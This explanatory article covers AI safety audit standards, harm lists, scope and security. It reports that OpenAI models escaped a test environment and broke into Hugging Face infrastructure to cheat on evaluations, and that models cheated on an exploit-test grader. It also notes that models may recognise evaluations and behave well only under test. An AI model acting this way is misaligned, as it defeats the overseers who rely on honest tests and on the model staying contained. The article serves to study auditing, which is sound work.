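# Safety auditing standards for AI: what to assess and why there is no international agreement

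## What an AI safety audit is, and the three kinds of standard it needs

An AI safety audit is an outside examination of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, against stated criteria. By late 2026, state laws and a White House accord called for such audits. But no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026).

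Some of the trouble comes from inconsistent vocabulary. Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI* that people who write about AI oversight often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and at other times treat them as quite distinct. When a buyer reads that outsiders have "audited" a chatbot, the audit could have been anything from an afternoon of test questions to a months-long inspection of the company.

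### The terms, applied to one claim

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot refuses to help anyone carry out a ransomware attack, in which an intruder encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The company is the *developer* if it trained the model behind the chatbot or substantially extended what an existing model could do. A shop that only puts the chatbot on its website is not a developer. The model is a *frontier model* if it is general-purpose and at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore drop out of the category because other models have improved.

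An *evaluation* is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. For example, an evaluator might send a chatbot a thousand requests for help with ransomware and count the refusals. The result may be just a number, say 940, with no judgement on whether it is good enough. *Verification* checks whether a specific claim is true. If the developer has published the figure of 940, a verifier might rerun the requests or check the logs of the original test. Even an accurate figure could be uninformative, because all the requests might have been easy to refuse.

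*Red-teaming* is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the chatbot misbehave, for example by presenting a harmful request as the plot of a novel or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Bogen distinguishes two aims that call for different testers. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of people who are free to choose their own methods, while a test of one particular safeguard, as in the ransomware case, may go better with specialists who work to fixed definitions and protocols. A trick that works disproves the unqualified claim that the chatbot refuses, but a failed search shows only that these testers found no such trick in the time they had.

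Most outside evaluators currently have *black-box access*, according to Brundage and colleagues. They can send requests and read the replies, but they cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its intermediate computations. A black-box tester can count refusals but has to guess whether they come from the model's training or from a separate filter in front of it.

An *audit* may draw on all of these activities. It is a systematic, evidence-based examination in which a qualified party concludes whether claims are true or stated criteria are met. An auditor of the ransomware claim would test the chatbot and also read the developer's test records, ask who can switch the safeguard off, and check whether customers use the version that the developer tested.

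*Assurance* is a broader term that covers audits, red-teaming and impact assessments. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, adopt the British government's definition of it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. *Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard, such as a certificate that the chatbot meets a published rule on refusing cyberattack requests. *Going pro?* uses the word differently, for the recognition of a professional's competence, such as an auditor's. *Accreditation* is official recognition that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service grants it.

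A *third party* is an assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer. Groves and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review. They class a hired auditor as a second party, but concede that the line is not always clear in practice.

### What an assurance engagement contains

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international rules for accountants, has a general standard for checking claims about things other than past financial results. The current version is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which was issued with a framework that explains its terms. The framework lists IT systems and compliance with regulation as possible subjects, so a chatbot's refusals would fit. The IAASB uses "audit" only for financial statements and calls this kind of check an "assurance engagement", but it has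 the same structure as an audit in the sense defined above. It has five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

The parties are the practitioner (the auditor), the responsible party (here the developer) and the intended users, such as a hospital buying the chatbot or an insurer covering it. The developer can be one of the intended users, but not the only one. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, so a company's internal safety team cannot provide this kind of assurance about the company's own product, however good its tests are.

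The framework separates the underlying subject matter from the information about it. In the running example, the subject matter is how the chatbot behaves when people ask for ransomware, and the information is the developer's statement that the chatbot refuses. In an *attestation* engagement, someone other than the auditor, often the responsible party, measures the subject matter, and the auditor checks the result. In a *direct* engagement, the auditor measures it. Either way, the subject matter has to be identifiable and consistently measurable. For a product that changes every few weeks, that presumably means naming a version and its settings.

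Criteria are the benchmarks, and they have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the users. Reliability means that different practitioners, in similar circumstances, would reach reasonably consistent results. "Refuses to help with ransomware" is an unreliable criterion because practitioners could disagree about whether help includes an explanation of how file encryption works, or a refusal that ends with a useful hint. A criterion that covered only requests in English might be incomplete, since a buyer with customers elsewhere would want to know about other languages. Under the framework, vague descriptions of expectations can't serve as criteria, and criteria too poor for a thorough engagement are also too poor for a light one.

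Audit evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. More evidence may not make up for poor quality, so testing a system on ten thousand easy requests does not replace testing it on a hundred hard ones. What the auditor observes directly is generally more reliable than what the developer's staff say. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined and does not show that the process will keep working.

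The auditor's report gives one of two levels of assurance. Under *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for instance that the developer's statement is fair in all material respects. Under *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything suggesting a material misstatement. A hurried reader could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible in AI audits.

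Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must decline an assurance engagement if a precondition such as suitable criteria is missing and the parties cannot supply it. The exception is an engagement required by law, but even then the practitioner may not claim to have followed the standard. A legislature can therefore oblige a firm to perform an AI audit that the profession's own rules would not recognise as one. The IAASB also distinguishes assurance from "agreed-upon procedures", in which a practitioner carries out tests agreed in advance with the client and reports the findings without a conclusion. An outside laboratory that runs a set of prompts agreed with the developer and publishes the refusal rate is arguably performing agreed-upon procedures.

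### Criteria standards, procedure standards and auditor standards

Financial auditing works because it relies on three kinds of rules. Accounting rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards, set out how a company must present its finances. Auditing rules, such as the International Standards on Auditing, govern how the auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. The third kind governs the auditors themselves, through a code of ethics and independence, quality-control requirements for firms, licences from bodies such as the California Board of Accountancy, and supervision by a regulator such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States.

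AI audits need a counterpart to each. A *criteria standard* specifies what a safe system or company must achieve. For the chatbot, it might require refusal of at least 99 in 100 requests within defined categories, including disguised requests, in every language the product supports. A *procedure standard* specifies how to carry out and report an audit, including how many requests to use, who writes them, what access the auditor gets, and what happens if the developer updates the model halfway through. An *auditor standard* specifies who may audit and sets rules on competence and independence. A document that tells developers how to run their own safety tests is a criteria standard, even though it reads like a procedure standard, because an auditor would measure the developer against it.

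Without criteria for passing, even an excellent audit can't reach a sound verdict. Suppose a skilled, independent firm follows a demanding procedure and reports that a chatbot refused 940 of 1,000 requests. The firm has no standard for deciding whether that is a pass. It can compare the result with the developer's own promise, which is useful for identifying companies that break their word on safety. But then a developer that promised 90% passes and a more ambitious rival that promised 99% fails, even though their chatbots are identical.

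If a standard has criteria but no procedure, one auditor might send fifty plainly worded requests through the public website, while another spends a month on disguised ones, with access to the developer's logs. Both could report that the chatbot meets the 99% rule, and a reader could not tell the two reports apart.

If an audit has standards for criteria and procedure but none for auditors, its weak point is the people who carry it out. A firm may follow every prescribed step but have nobody on staff who can tell whether a half-refusal contained enough working code to help a criminal. Or it may depend on the developer for most of its income and resolve each doubtful reply in the developer's favour.

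ISAE 3000 supplies part of what is missing. It is a procedure standard that relies on auditor standards. Practitioners must work under an ethics code and firm-level quality control at least as demanding as the accountants' own, and the engagement leader must be competent in both the subject and assurance. People who are not accountants may use it if they meet these requirements. The IAASB (2026) has published amendments to ISAE 3000 on the use of outside experts, which apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026 and would matter to any accountant who has to hire a malware specialist. ISAE 3000 does not set a level of safety for chatbots. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) contains no AI project. The closest item is gathering information on other specialised engagements, such as the tagging of digital reports.

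Legislators have faced the same problem. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to create a state commission on AI standards, describes repeated attempts to require independent AI audits, none of which had become law by July 2026. The analysis attributes this to the lack of a framework for who may audit, what standards auditors must apply, and how to ensure they are independent and competent. It relies on a letter from business groups that opposed an auditing bill and had reason to call the field unready. But supporters of audits hold much the same view. Brundage and colleagues place high-quality standards first among the challenges they want solved.

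Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed on its purpose and on the technical, legal and risk-management expertise it requires, but disagreed on how to apply that expertise. Some felt that standards narrow what an assessor looks at. This objection is strong against a criteria standard that amounts to a fixed list of test prompts, because a developer could train its chatbot to pass them, but it is much weaker against rules on independence.

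### From airline screens to frontier developers

Histories of algorithm audits usually start with SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. In 1976 the airline began placing SABRE terminals in travel agencies. By the airline's own account, reported in the business case study *Distribution at American Airlines*, the first 200 brought in $20.1 million a year in extra passenger revenue. The system also sold other airlines' flights. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts what followed. American's employees learned that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best match, and a group doing what staff called "screen science" chose sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Federal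 antitrust investigations followed, and American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system.

Congress's audit office found in the GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) that before 1984 the airline-owned systems, not just American's, listed their owners' flights first. The Civil Aeronautics Board banned biased displays in 1984 and required each system to tell anyone who asked which criteria it used to order flights and how much weight each carried. US airlines had given up their stakes in the systems by the time the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) set the ban to lapse on 31 July 2004.

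According to the fuller account by Sandvig and colleagues, the system's daily users and the airlines it disadvantaged found the fault, and the investigators came afterwards. The California committee instead credits "an audit" with the discovery. The case contributed a criterion (no biased displays) and a duty to disclose.

Sandvig and colleagues took the word "audit" from social science. In the 1970s economists at the US housing department developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers matched résumés that differed only in a name suggesting the applicant's race. The subjects of such a study must not know about it, whereas a financial auditor arranges a visit and asks to see the company's accounts. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed investigating internet platforms covertly, from outside. This second origin of the term helps explain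 why "AI audit" can still mean either a test without the company's cooperation or an inspection that depends on it.

Journalists and users uncovered several of the next cases that the California committee describes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, rated Black people as more likely to reoffend than white people, even after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it. Both cases concerned unfair treatment by a single algorithm, which outsiders could detect by comparing outcomes.

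There is more to audit at a frontier developer. Its models are general-purpose, and some of the risk comes from things customers can't see, such as models the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, with deep access to non-public information. Government testers have already had some inside access. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release, and developers then addressed them.

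The companies' position has also changed. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported third-party testing but wrote that the standards for it would take years of iteration. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. By then, Illinois's legislature had passed a bill requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but that phrase does not yet have a settled meaning in AI, as it does in accountancy.

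## Which harms an audit should cover, and the competing lists

Before auditing a frontier developer, someone has to settle the audit's *scope*, meaning which harms the auditor looks for and whether the auditor examines a model, a product, one customer's use of the product or the whole company. Five published lists differ on which harms to include.

Brundage and colleagues proposed their list in January 2026 as part of a plan for auditing frontier developers. Anthropic (2026) followed in June with its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals written mainly for the US government. California's list is in SB 53, a law on frontier developers, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025). The European Union's list is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a code that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign. The oldest and broadest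 list is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for any organisation that builds or uses AI.

| List | Harms named | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Intentional misuse; unintended system behaviour; information security; emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI | The company's action or inaction must link directly to the harm |
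| Anthropic | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research that could accelerate the other three | Only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| California SB 53 | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; evasion of human control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
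| EU Code of Practice | Always: the same four kinds of weapon; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation. Also any other systemic risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | The risk must be specific to the most advanced models, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale |
| NIST | Harms to people, organisations and ecosystems | None; each organisation sets its own tolerance |

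NIST's chart of AI harms, which *Framing AI risks* gives in text form, includes damage to a person's civil liberties, discrimination against a group, a company's loss of money or reputation, and harm to the financial system, supply chains and the natural environment. SB 53 and the NIST framework are addressed to the organisations that build or use AI, not to auditors, but an auditor who checks compliance with either one works from its list of harms.

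The four lists for frontier models all include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although Brundage and colleagues class loss of control as unintended behaviour. Only Anthropic gives automated AI research its own category, while the EU Code treats it as a source of risk. Anthropic's four areas leave out model theft, which its framework covers separately through a duty to maintain a security programme.

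These lists can treat the same case differently. Suppose a criminal gets the chatbot from the previous section to write ransomware and launches an attack with it. Brundage and colleagues would call this misuse, and Anthropic would call it an offensive cyber operation. The EU Code covers it if the chatbot significantly lowers the barriers to large-scale attacks. SB 53 does not count it as a catastrophic risk, however large the damage, because the cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision, and here a person was in charge throughout.

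Or suppose a lonely user comes to depend on the chatbot, which then encourages him to harm himself. Brundage and colleagues list this harm, and NIST's list includes it as a harm to a person's safety. Anthropic and SB 53 leave it out. SB 53 would exclude it however many users were affected, because the law counts only casualties from a single incident. The EU Code gives public mental health as an example of a risk to consider, but its mandatory category on manipulation concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

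### How company policies and laws compare

Brundage and colleagues used their own four categories to grade company policies (with examples from seven firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta), SB 53 together with New York's RAISE Act, and the EU Code. All of these fully include information security. Only the EU Code fully includes misuse and unintended behaviour, which the company policies and state laws include in part. The company policies and the EU Code partly include emergent social phenomena, and the two state laws don't include them at all. The companies share a single grade in each category, so a reader can't tell whether a partial grade means that every firm covers the category in part or that a few cover it fully.

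They then tested their categories on the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations.

This is decent evidence that the list doesn't miss any major type of sudden, reportable harm from general-purpose models. But the people who drew up the categories also sorted the incidents into them, and a category as broad as "unintended system behaviour" will fit many kinds of incident. An incident log is also unlikely to pick up slow harms, such as a profession losing its skills, and it can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Past incidents are therefore little help in deciding how much time auditors should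 spend on the risk of a biological attack.

### The case for a narrow list

The argument for a narrow list rests on severity, measurability and traceability.

The argument for choosing harms by severity is that auditors' time is scarce and should go to the worst ones. Anthropic chose its four areas because the potential harm is severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, for example, the way a firm can rerun a biased hiring round.

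One objection is that risk, as NIST defines it, depends on both the size of a harm and its likelihood, so a frequent, moderate harm can outweigh a rare, grave one. If a chatbot contributed to one death in each of 60 towns, the total would exceed SB 53's death threshold, but no single incident would reach it. Anthropic replies that other institutions should deal with other harms, and argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. This answers the objection only where a state does regulate those harms.

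Measurability is a reason to start with the harms that have workable tests and to describe the others without certifying anything about them, but it does not favour the four areas on the short lists. An audit needs criteria that different auditors would apply in the same way, and NIST reports that the field has no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. A short list would let researchers concentrate on a few problems, but the harms on the short lists are not especially measurable. Loss of control appears on all of them, and the Code of Practice lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a source of risk. A model with that ability might behave well only during the test. Discrimination is missing from the short lists, although an auditor can often detect it by comparing outcomes for two groups.

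### The traceability test

The third premise is that an audit can hold a company accountable only for harm the company contributed to. Brundage and colleagues would focus audits on risks where a company's action or inaction "can be directly linked to harmful outcomes".

An audit can cover a harm if the auditor can see the developer's decision that led to it and measure the effect. If a developer loosens a filter and criminals then use the chatbot for ransomware, an auditor can examine the record of the change and the attacks that followed. Users' dependence on a chatbot that its developer tuned for longer conversations could meet the same test. But if thousands of employers buy AI from a dozen suppliers and cut their clerical staff, no single developer's decision accounts for the result. Brundage and colleagues leave such structural risks out of their audit design, including the loss of analytical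 skills, economic transformation and society's greater exposure to power cuts. They say they don't oppose audits of these risks, and that companies could be required to publish relevant information.

The word "inaction" makes the test loose, because almost any harm follows something the developer could have prevented. An auditor therefore needs a criteria standard that sets out which precautions a careful developer would have taken. SB 53 partly addresses this in its definition of catastrophic risk. The developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm, and information from a model doesn't count if people could get substantially the same information from a public source other than an AI model of this kind. An auditor would have to check what a criminal could have found in a library or with a search engine.

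Traceability also shaped the EU's list. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the code listed infringement of fundamental rights as a core risk, but the third draft moved it to a secondary group. The drafters reasoned that developers of general-purpose models don't directly know about many of their uses, so the companies that build products on those models should be responsible.

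But the companies downstream may not know enough either. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, that customers may not recognise the risks of their own use, and that developers may not disclose how they measured risk. Some harms can then be no one's responsibility. The obvious remedy is to audit the customers as well, but then traceability only helps decide whom to audit for a given harm and is no longer a reason to keep the list short. Brundage and colleagues apply the test and still include emotional dependence in their list.

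### The case for a wide list

Supporters of a wide list start with harms that are already happening. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object that talk of runaway systems and extinction draws attention away from what AI is doing to people and their rights now. Auditors can investigate these present harms by interviewing victims and checking records. The usual reply is that there is no second chance after a catastrophe, so somebody has to look for the risk before there are any victims. That is a good reason to include catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify leaving out present harms.

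A second premise concerns rights. A person turned down for a job because of race has suffered a wrong whether or not 50 others have too, so a casualty threshold makes no sense for this kind of harm. But rights and protections can conflict. The EU Code's examples of risks include both threats to freedom of expression and the spread of hateful content. A stricter filter may reduce hateful content but also restrict free expression, and an auditor has no authority to decide the right balance. An auditor can, however, check factual questions about procedures. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want audits to verify that people affected by a decision can challenge the data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy.

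The last premise is that somebody chooses every list. Domino and Weedon argue that classifications of AI risk come from institutions with their own incentives, and that companies' versions can influence which risks the public takes seriously. Governments have incentives too. According to a notice on the website for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice gives no indication that these harms had become less common. The revision is still in progress.

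An author with a stake in regulation, as Anthropic has, can still write a correct list. Most of Anthropic's four areas also appear in California's law and the EU Code, which is some evidence that it did not simply pick what suited it. Domino and Weedon could reply that the lists aren't independent, because companies helped supply the vocabulary. The argument about who chooses the harms is a reason to make authors explain publicly why they left harms out, as Brundage and colleagues did for structural risks, but it does not establish that any particular harm belongs on a list.

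Wide lists are harder to use in practice because they tend to lack a pass mark. SB 813, a California bill, would have a commission write criteria for judging whether a system's risk is "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the populations affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. That test would be too vague to audit against until the commission made it more exact. An auditor working from NIST's framework alone could only hold a company to the limit the company had set for itself.

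The EU Code is a workable compromise on breadth. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess the four specified risks and are also expected to identify other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers search for these other risks themselves, and one that doesn't look very hard will find few. An auditor could check the search, for example by comparing the developer's list with complaints from its users.

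### Model, system, deployment or company

An auditor also has to decide whether to examine a model, a system, a deployment or the whole company. A *model* is the trained set of weights. A *system* adds the instructions, filters, search tools and memory around it. A *deployment* is a system used in one setting, such as a chatbot on a hospital's help desk. The company includes the models and systems, the computers, the staff and the way they make decisions. Usage varies here too. In the Code of Practice, "model" can cover many versions at once, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

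Brundage and colleagues argue that the company should be the main unit of an audit. They want auditors to avoid "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a public chatbot refuses 99% of ransomware requests. The developer may also run an internal version without the chatbot's filter, which the auditor never saw. An engineer may relax the filter or connect a new tool a week later, so the tested configuration no longer exists. A user may get an encryption routine in one conversation and a script for finding files in another, each harmless alone, and someone may then combine them. A thief may copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded training cluster and run them without a filter. Thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

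To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence on models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware matters partly because computing time that the company can't account for may point to an undisclosed training run or internal use. Anthropic similarly proposes risk reports that would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally.

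An incident from the summer of 2026 supports the wider view. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to collect data that would help them cheat on evaluations. Domino and Weedon recount that an independent investigation did not cover governance as part of its scope, but still described several human design decisions and configurations that contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May, a warning that tests of the model alone could not have revealed.

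The company is not always the right unit to audit, though. A careful developer can sell a good model to a clinic that uses it badly, and an auditor who infers from the developer's record that the clinic is safe makes an abstraction error in the other direction. Brundage and colleagues accept that other assessments have to cover particular sectors and deployments. They also point out that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the model it uses. Deployment audits can also fail because their scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

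It seems best to audit whatever the claim is about. An auditor would examine the system to check the claim "this version refuses ransomware requests" and the company to check the claim "this developer manages its risks well."

### The health-care algorithm

A case from American health care tests both parts of scope. Health systems buy software that selects patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The full article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, cites industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

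The software gave each patient a risk score by predicting future health-care costs. The programmes have a limited number of places, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, so a patient's rank could decide whether they got help. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But cost was a poor measure of need, because unequal access to care meant that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill. If two equally sick people will receive $10,000 and $7,000 of treatment, a perfect forecast of spending ranks the first above the second.

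At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that they studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's own check partly addresses this limitation. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the company confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

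Most of the lists would not have covered this harm. The software was not a general-purpose model, so it falls outside all four lists for frontier AI. Even if a hospital used a frontier model for the same job, SB 53 and Anthropic's four areas would not cover it. "Unintended system behaviour" is an awkward fit, because the software did what its designers intended. Under the EU Code, developers could include it as non-discrimination, in the part of the list they fill in themselves. Only NIST's list clearly includes it, and NIST also warns that a metric may reflect factors unrelated to the impact that matters.

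The harm passes the traceability test. Although the manufacturer did not cause unequal access to care, it chose what to predict, and changing that choice removed most of the bias on the measure used. Changing one decision and seeing whether the harm shrinks is about the most direct way an auditor could establish such a link.

The choice of unit matters just as much. An auditor of the model would have compared predicted with actual costs, found the predictions equally accurate for both groups and passed the model. An auditor of the manufacturer might have found a well-run firm with sound records. A deployment audit reveals the fault by comparing which patients were selected with how ill they were. To explain the fault, however, an auditor needs to know what the software predicts and from which data. Obermeyer and colleagues note that outside researchers can often document a disparity but have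 to guess at its cause, because companies keep such details secret.

Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude from the case that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision. In this case an auditor could have found the problem without judging the health system's aims, which one could argue is not an auditor's job. The declared aim was to help patients with complex health needs, but the software predicted spending. An auditor with ordinary medical records could have checked whether spending tracked need equally well for both groups.

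## Security harm, with the AI system as target, as tool and as actor

"Security" has three meanings in proposals for AI audits. The AI system can be a *target*, as when a thief copies a model's weights or a hacker reads its users' conversations. It can be a *tool*, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write ransomware. It can be an *actor*, as when a system breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Brundage and colleagues distinguish these as information security, misuse and unintended behaviour, but some documents have no obvious place for the system as actor. For example, NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against people who attack with AI, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

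An auditor needs different evidence for each meaning of security harm, because a developer can protect its model weights well and still sell a chatbot that helps criminals. Even a chatbot that never helps criminals may do damage while carrying out a legitimate task.

### The system as target

Most proposals for protecting AI systems from attack concentrate on the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone who steals a model like it can run the copy with only enough computing power and the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most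 capable of its time.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and proposed five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop. A Level 1 system stops amateurs, and a Level 2 system stops most professional hackers looking for an easy victim. A Level 3 system stops crime syndicates and disloyal employees. A Level 4 system stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and a Level 5 system stops even their top-priority operations.

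Each level keeps the measures of the level below and adds more. At Level 2, the company keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, and outsiders review its security. At Level 3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team tries to break in. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy a two-terabyte model.

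To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. Experts then rated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. They agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public. A finding that a company has every Level 2 measure is therefore probably a better guide to its real security than the same finding at Level 4.

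RAND describes its lists as information for security teams, not a compliance regime. It limited them to theft of the weights, setting aside tampering with a model, theft of training data, and misuse through a product's normal interface. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since applied the same approach to technical know-how, with 44 methods of attack and its own five levels. Know-how is harder to audit than weights because an employee can pass on some valuable techniques in a short conversation, leaving no copies of a file for an auditor to trace.

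Auditors already have established standards for ordinary company security. ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, sets requirements for an information security management system, the way a company identifies risks to its information, chooses protections and checks that they work. An outside body can certify that a company meets them. SOC 2 is an American type of report in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

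Both are suited to protecting user data, but the company has a lot of influence over what the auditor examines. For instance, it decides which parts of the business an ISO certificate covers. A certificate for the platform that stores customers' conversations is not evidence that the computers used to train the company's next model are secure.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It addresses some of the tampering that RAND leaves out. A developer that passes model components to others must publish a digital fingerprint of each one, so that the recipient can check whether anyone has altered it. The developer must also record where its public training data came from, in case someone has planted harmful material there. An auditor can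 check both requirements with little room for argument.

The provision on weights is much looser. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential, but the standard does not define "proportionate". It recommends independent security testers but does not require them. It lets companies that run AI systems consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose protections. In January 2026, ETSI was still writing a companion document on how to assess conformity, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the organisation has matched its requirements to the EU's AI Act, NIST's profile and Singapore's guidelines, which should help a company reuse its evidence in several places.

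There is no agreement on how much security a particular model needs. Suppose the developer of the ransomware chatbot has every measure on RAND's Level 2 list. An auditor who thinks the main threat is ordinary crime might call that proportionate, while one who expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal the weights would fail the company. The second auditor's demands may also be impossible to meet today. More than 50 participants, including staff from AI laboratories and chip suppliers, are still working out how to reach Level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. RAND suggests matching the protection to the danger the model poses, so an auditor needs to know what a thief could do with the weights.

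### The system as tool

Developers use *capability tests* to estimate what malicious users could do with a model. In cybersecurity, a common type is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario, and the model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A *cyber range* is a more elaborate version in which the model works its way through a simulated network. Testers usually switch off the product's safety filters to find out the most the model can do.

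These tests have become much harder. Anthropic started with 40 capture-the-flag challenges in February 2025, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and by the time of Claude Mythos 5 it was also testing whether models could find previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of these tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model before July 2026.

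OpenAI's grading software accepted a correct answer without checking whether the model had found it in the intended way, and the company later discovered that many of its models had cheated to get answers. An auditor would therefore have to read records of how the models reached their answers before using the score as evidence of hacking skill.

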